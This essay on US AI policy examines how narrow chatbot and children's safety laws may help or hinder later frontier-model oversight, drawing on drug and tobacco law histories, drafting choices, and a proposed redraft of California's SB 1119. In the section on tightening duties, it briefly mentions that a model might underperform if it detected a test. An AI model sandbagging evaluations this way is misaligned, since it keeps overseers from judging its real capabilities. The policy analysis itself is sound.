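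Congress passed no frontier law that year, partly because survey respondents can support one policy without giving up another. A respondent can support frontier oversight, cheaper housing and better hospitals all at once, while a Senate leader has to choose which of them gets a week of debate. Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) distinguish between supporting a climate policy and giving it priority, since governments have limited time, money and capacity. A poll that asked voters which other bill they would postpone for frontier oversight would tell a senator much more.

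Support also tends to shrink once opponents campaign. In *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor studied two carbon tax proposals that Washington State voters rejected in 2016 and 2018. They estimate that the campaigns reduced support by 20 percentage points. AI companies could pay for a similar campaign, though they might find it harder to persuade households that they would bear the cost.

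Public opinion does not set the congressional agenda in any simple way either. Schiff cites a 2019 study of 100 policy topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. Voters may not punish a party for ignoring AI. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI and jobs, but note that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. Neither party therefore gains an obvious advantage by forcing a vote.

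All this limits what we can infer about Congress from the crowding-out experiments. Suppose a children's law cut support for mandatory standards by 15 points, as much as the green nudge cut support for the carbon tax in the first study. Support would fall from 78 to 63 percent, still a comfortable majority, and Congress was not acting even with 78 percent support. Survey experiments also can't reproduce competition for committee time or bargains over preemption.

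### How a small law can lead to a larger one

Laws also change the politics that come after them, which political scientists call policy feedback. In an influential 1993 account, Paul Pierson distinguished two ways this happens. A law gives some people money, staff or a reason to organise, and it shapes how the public thinks about a problem. In the usual American example, Social Security gave older people a steady income and a shared interest in protecting it, and older people became some of the country's most reliable voters.

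Climate researchers have turned this into advice about sequencing, the order in which governments adopt policies. In 2015 Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued that governments should start with support for clean energy, because this creates companies and workers who then want stricter climate policy. As clean energy gets cheaper, a later carbon price is also less of a burden. The same reasoning would favour starting AI regulation with laws that create auditors, testing staff and incident records.

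Feedback can also entrench a weak law. Companies that have paid to comply with one set of rules may resist a different set, and a firm that sells age checks gains nothing from a law on testing models for cyberattacks. An early law therefore works as a stepping stone only if it creates a constituency that benefits from the next law.

### Two laws that began with labels

American drug law grew stronger over more than half a century. In 1906 Congress banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines and required labels to name certain dangerous ingredients, such as opium and cocaine, but sellers did not need approval. Government chemists, whose bureau later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), enforced the act. By 1933 FDA officials knew the law's gaps well enough to fill an exhibition, which the press called the Chamber of Horrors, with harmful products that were still legal.

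Congress still spent five years on a replacement. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize it only because the company had called it an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The 1938 act then required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used that requirement to keep thalidomide off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects abroad. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs work and to get the agency's express approval before selling a new one.

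The policy sequence for cigarettes stalled. In 1964, the year the surgeon general reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the FTC adopted a rule requiring health warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress replaced it in 1965 with a milder law. The law required a warning on packets, but it barred the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until 1969 and barred states from requiring different warnings on packets. A second law, signed in 1970, took cigarette advertising off radio and television and stopped states from restricting it on health grounds.

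In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes under the 1938 act. The Supreme Court stopped it in 2000 by five votes to four, in part because Congress had passed several tobacco laws since 1965 without giving the agency that power. The narrow laws had become a legal argument against broader regulation. The FDA did not get authority over tobacco until 2009, 44 years after the first label law.

The tobacco industry was rich and had loyal defenders in Congress, so strict federal regulation might have taken decades anyway. The nature of the harm also mattered, because smokers died one at a time, many years after they started, while the medicine had killed its victims within weeks and the cause was obvious. But the tobacco case is better evidence of displacement than most, because the 1965 act removed a stronger rule the FTC had already adopted.

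Children's privacy is a closer parallel to the present chatbot bills. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998 and left its enforcement to the FTC, which asked in 2000 for a law protecting everyone's privacy online. Congress had still not passed one by the end of 2025. Later attempts failed largely over whether to override state laws and let individuals sue, so the children's law may have had little to do with their failure. The case does show that a broader law doesn't necessarily follow when an existing agency wants more authority.

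### Conditions that favour each outcome

| Condition | A stronger law becomes more likely | A stronger law becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| How people see the small law | As a first step with known limits | As the solution |
| What problem it addresses | A separate one, or an openly partial share of the same one | The same one, under the same name |
| What it leaves behind | Staff, records and powers that officials can reuse | A label or a single duty |
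| What it does to other authorities | Leaves them free to act | Overrides states or ties an agency's hands |
| Who gains from it | Groups that want the next step too | Companies that want the rules to stay as they are |
| How the harm appears | Suddenly, with a clear cause | Slowly, or out of sight |

The first two rows rest mainly on experiments with ordinary citizens, and the others on a small number of histories, so none of them is a general rule of politics. They also interact. For example, the drug law left behind a capable office, but it took a disaster to get Congress to act on what that office knew.

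Advocates can influence the first row most easily. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. The 2019 result on telling people how little the nudge achieves supports that advice. It is less clear whether legislators would cooperate, since a senator who has just passed a bill wants to present it as a major success.

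By these conditions, the electricity law of December 2026 should do little harm to frontier oversight, because few voters would mistake a rule on power lines for control over AI models. It also gives a frontier regulator little to use. Senator Kennedy's kill-switch bill would be riskier, since the AI Policy Institute found that 86 percent of voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A children's law that also overrode state frontier laws would most resemble the cigarette act of 1965.

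## Drafting a bill that keeps frontier oversight within reach

The drafters of a narrow AI bill decide much of what a later frontier law can build on, such as trained auditors, usable records and freedom for states to go further. Those drafting a frontier bill face the same choices, but with stronger opponents.

### One broad bill or several narrow ones

The main test of the broad approach is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. Bullock counts 45 sections in it. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes frontier audits, heavier penalties for fraud committed with AI, layoff notices, teacher training and research on liquid cooling for data centres. Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. In the draft's central trade, Lori Trahan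 accepted them in return for federal oversight of frontier developers.

A broad bill also brings in existing disputes. The draft would have renewed a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a long-term renewal had already stalled, partly over objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. The fraud and layoff sections would probably also have involved the House committees on the judiciary and the workforce.

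Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Preemption drew much of the criticism. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state.

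Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced only the draft's frontier core, as the FRONTIER Act, and it went to two House committees. Bullock had judged the draft worse than nothing, but in *What They’re Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, he calls the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The split may deserve less credit than it seems to, because the sponsors also narrowed preemption, as the critics had asked. Splitting the bill also removed the draft's testing budget and its protection for whistleblowers. A drafter who splits a bill should keep the money and staff with the duties that depend on them, and leave out the teacher training.

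### An existing agency or a new office

An existing agency has lawyers, procedures for writing rules and a congressional committee that will defend it. Bullock thinks the power to write rules matters most. Illinois's frontier law requires audits but gives no state agency explicit power to define them, so the law has to rely on phrases such as "demonstrated competence" to define them. The Commerce Department could set clearer terms through licences and rules on conflicts of interest.

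An existing agency tends to treat a new subject like its old ones. A new office can hire for the job, but it starts without staff and is an obvious target for cuts. Common Sense Media's *AB 1064*, a fact sheet on the California children's bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, gives a rare estimate of the cost. The bill's projected cost fell from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands after amendments removed its oversight board, audits and incident reporting, among other things.

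A new office inside an existing department avoids some of these problems if Congress writes its duties and budget into law. A president can still deprive such an office of resources, but cannot abolish it by memo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, was established by executive order rather than by statute. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks.

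Daniel King proposes keeping testing separate from enforcement. The government's testing centre would supply methods, while other officials would license auditors and punish violations. Companies may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them. But this separation could repeat the problem of June 2026, when the officials who understood the models had no power to issue orders. Requiring testers to report serious findings to the enforcer would reduce that risk.

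### A stand-alone bill or a vehicle

Most stand-alone bills wait a long time for a vote. The 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That count evidently excludes the electricity bill that the House passed the same week.

Nebraska shows how easily one bill can carry another into law. Senator Eliot Bostar's LB1185 would have required chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to follow a protocol when users mention suicide, with extra safeguards for minors. Senator Mike Jacobson was carrying LB525, a farm-data privacy bill, for the governor. The same committee had heard both. In March 2026, senators voted 34 to 0 to add the chatbot text to the farm bill (Unicameral Update, *Ag privacy bill amended to include AI protections, advanced*). The governor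 approved the result on 14 April (Nebraska Legislature, *Legislative Bill 525*, 2026), and the legislature shelved Bostar's separate bill three days later (FastDemocracy, *LB 1185*, 2026). Hardly anyone opposed either half, so the case is little guide to how this approach would work for a law with rich opponents.

In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws put it into a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But under the Byrd rule, senators can strike provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, so in June the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition of federal broadband money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Transformer that the new funding was "a fig leaf". The rewrite did not hide the policy, and that month 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, urged Congress to remove the moratorium.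 The Senate later did.

Frontier audits would fit badly in a reconciliation bill because they barely affect the budget. The defence bill suits them better, as the chip controls show, but leaders settle much of its final text in private. In December 2025 they dropped another block on state AI laws from it. John Thune had called that measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. An audit requirement could be dropped the same way. It is probably safer to introduce a stand-alone bill, let a committee find its faults in public, and then look for a larger bill to attach it to.

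### A fixed duty or one that tightens

A fixed computing threshold can go out of date within a couple of years. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft provided for annual recommendations on updating its definitions, starting by 2028, but the recommendations would not change the definitions by themselves.

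Daniel King proposes letting officials lower the threshold as well as raise it. He would also cover any model that scores high enough on tests the Commerce Department designates. A drafter could use the same idea to tighten a duty:

> If a covered model passes a designated test of its ability to attack computer networks, its developer must obtain an independent test of its safeguards before giving anyone else access.

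Such a clause may be easier to pass than a strict duty on everyone, because few models may meet the condition on the day of the vote. It is also easier to evade, because a developer could avoid running the test and a model might underperform if it detected the test. Officials therefore need the right to run the test themselves. After *Loper Bright*, the statute should name the abilities that trigger the duty and leave the agency to choose only the tests. Incident reports and whistleblower protection should not depend on a test, since they matter most when the tests have missed something.

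### Protecting stronger rules

If a bill doesn't say how it affects other laws, a court may later read it as limiting an agency's powers under them, as the Supreme Court did with earlier tobacco laws when the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes. A children's bill can guard against a similar ruling with one sentence: "Nothing in this Act limits the power of any agency or state to address other risks from artificial intelligence." Few legislators would vote against a children's bill because of that sentence.

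The same protection is harder to secure in a frontier bill, because some Republicans and companies support federal rules mainly to replace state ones. Their argument is reasonable, since, as Daniel King points out, contradictory state requirements could force a company to build separate products.

The June draft went much further than removing contradictions. It barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Bullock expects courts to judge state laws by their effect, as in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law reserved the regulation of slaughterhouse operations to the national government, so California could not ban the sale of meat from pigs slaughtered in a way it disapproved of, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same logic, a state chatbot law that a company could obey only by retraining its model might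 be overridden, even if the text mentioned only the finished chatbot. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. Child-safety groups therefore had good reason to oppose the bill, even though it was about catastrophic risks.

The draft's timing was also poor. Its bar on state laws would have taken effect immediately, while the first federal audits could have come a year after enactment, and both provisions would have expired after three years. In a statement on the July bill, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to leave state laws alone until their federal replacements were ready. A drafter who has to concede preemption can limit it to duties that the federal law imposes, start it when those duties start, and end it if a court strikes down those duties.

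Even a clause that preserves state law needs careful wording. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that such a clause did not stop a federal car-safety standard from overriding a conflicting state claim. The bill should also say that a state rule does not conflict with a federal one merely because it is stricter.

### Redrafting a chatbot audit bill

If a legislator in another state copied the audit provisions of California's SB 1119, the new bill would have the same gaps when judged by the five questions. It would omit developers that only license their models, internal use, and incident reports, and officials would normally see only a summary of each audit. Five edits would make the bill more useful for frontier risk while keeping it a children's bill.

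*Scope.* A company that supplies a chatbot's underlying model must give the chatbot's auditor its safety test results and enough access to repeat the tests. This requirement covers developers that only license their models, without making them responsible for chatbots they do not run.

The attorney general licenses auditors, can revoke their licences, and writes rules on their conflicts of interest. For chatbots built on frontier models, the audit team must include people who can test a model and check its security. Licence fees can cover part of the cost, as they would have under the June draft.

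*Access.* The auditor may test the chatbot with the children's filters on and off, which shows what the underlying model can do. The auditor must list anything the company withheld, a rule taken from the June draft. The full report goes to the attorney general in confidence. The California Legislature's *AB 2023*, a children's bill and the companion to SB 1119, came close to this. It would have sent audit reports to the attorney general within 90 days, mostly in confidence, with a public report each year from 2028.

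*Incidents.* The redraft requires a report within 72 hours of serious harm to a child or a failure of the model's safeguards. The June draft also counted safeguard failures as incidents, even if no one was hurt. A trick that gets a chatbot to talk to a 12-year-old about sex may also get it to help with hacking.

Bullock found that under the June draft, as under many audit laws, a company could hire an auditor, open its files and then ignore the recommendations. The redraft gives the operator 30 days to correct a serious weakness or explain in writing why it has not. It also lets the attorney general ask a court to pause the chatbot.

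The redraft still would not require anyone to check whether the model can help design a pathogen. But a later law could add this risk to the list and use auditors, access rights and reporting channels that already exist.

The vote estimates below are guesses for a chamber like the California Assembly, where a bill needs 41 votes to pass and SB 1119 passed 64 to 4. The only close comparison is the 59 to 12 vote in June 2025 on AB 1064, which at that point still covered more than companion chatbots (California Legislature, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*, 2025). The other columns are also judgments.

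| Edit | Votes lost | Likely opposition | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model suppliers must cooperate | 2–5 | Strong, from developers that sell to businesses | Moderate, since a federal law on model development could override it |
| State licenses auditors | 0–3 | Mild from industry, stronger from budget committees | Low |
| Auditors test the model | 3–8 | Strong, over trade secrets and security | Moderate, and lower if a company can go to court before handing over access |
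| Incident reports | 0–3 | Mild | Low, unless Congress reserves such reports to the federal government |
| Duty to correct | 2–5 | Moderate | Moderate where the weakness concerns what the chatbot says |

If every edit lost the most votes in its range and no member objected to more than one edit, the bill would get 40 votes, one short of passing. But the same members would object to several edits, so it would probably pass. The governor is a bigger obstacle, because Newsom signed SB 1119 after OpenAI had endorsed it, and the bill could lose that endorsement because of the access clause.

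The main legal risk is a free-speech challenge, and the original bill already carries some of that risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked, on free-speech grounds, a California requirement that online businesses assess and report on whether children might see harmful content on their services. An audit of how a chatbot talks to children could be challenged on the same grounds. A report that someone has bypassed a safeguard is easier to defend because it states a fact about security.

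The redraft does not require developers to report stolen model weights or to test models before their own staff use them, though both additions are tempting. Neither has much to do with children. Many state constitutions limit a bill to one subject, and although courts often read that limit generously, an opponent could argue that these additions violate it. They belong in a separate bill that uses the same definitions and auditors.

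### When additions sink the bill

A children's advocate could object to adding provisions that prepare for frontier oversight to a child-safety bill. SB 1119 passed almost unanimously, and each addition gives a company another reason to fight it or a governor another reason to veto it. If the bill fails, children go without time limits and crisis referrals for at least another year, for the sake of oversight provisions that a frontier law may never use. Voters face a similar risk if someone adds duties on model developers to a narrow election bill. Child-safety groups also helped to defeat preemption, and they may not help again if frontier advocates use their bills mainly to advance frontier oversight.

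This objection rules out any edit that does nothing for children, but it is weaker against the five edits above. Parents have their own reasons to want a qualified auditor who can test the chatbot and a company that must fix the problems the auditor finds. If the sponsor's vote count shows that even one of these edits would defeat the bill, the sponsor should drop that edit and keep the sentence protecting stronger rules.

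Cutting a bill down does not guarantee its survival either. AB 1064 began in 2025 as a broad scheme modelled on the EU's AI Act. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it included a new board, assessments by developers before and after release, independent audits and an incident reporting system. Legislators removed all of these, and in September they also took out the whistleblower protections, but Newsom still vetoed the bill.

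### Signs that a frame is confining a bill

AB 1064's history also shows which warning signs to watch for as a bill moves through the legislature. They appear in ordinary documents, usually before the final vote, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers drop out of scope | The definitions, compared with the previous version | The harm really does come from how others use the model |
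| Testing becomes disclosure | Verbs: "test" or "assess" gives way to "publish" or "describe" | No reliable test exists yet |
| The agency gets no technical staff | The fiscal analysis and the authorised budget | Another agency already has the staff and must share them |
| Sponsors call the issue settled | Press releases and floor speeches | They mean only the harm named in the bill |

The fiscal analysis is often the quickest way to check whether a bill still provides for real oversight. If the estimated cost has fallen by nine-tenths and the bill still calls for rigorous oversight, it probably no longer provides for the staff to carry it out. Small changes in how often audits are required also matter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the chatbot bill, SB 1119, described annual audits, but the signed version requires them every two years. If a product changes every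 few months, an auditor on that schedule will mostly examine versions that are no longer in use.

A sponsor's claim to have settled the issue is the hardest sign to interpret, because politicians exaggerate most of their achievements. The claim becomes a serious concern when colleagues start citing it as a reason not to schedule a frontier bill. A reporter can test it by asking the sponsor for which of the five questions the answer is yes under the new law.
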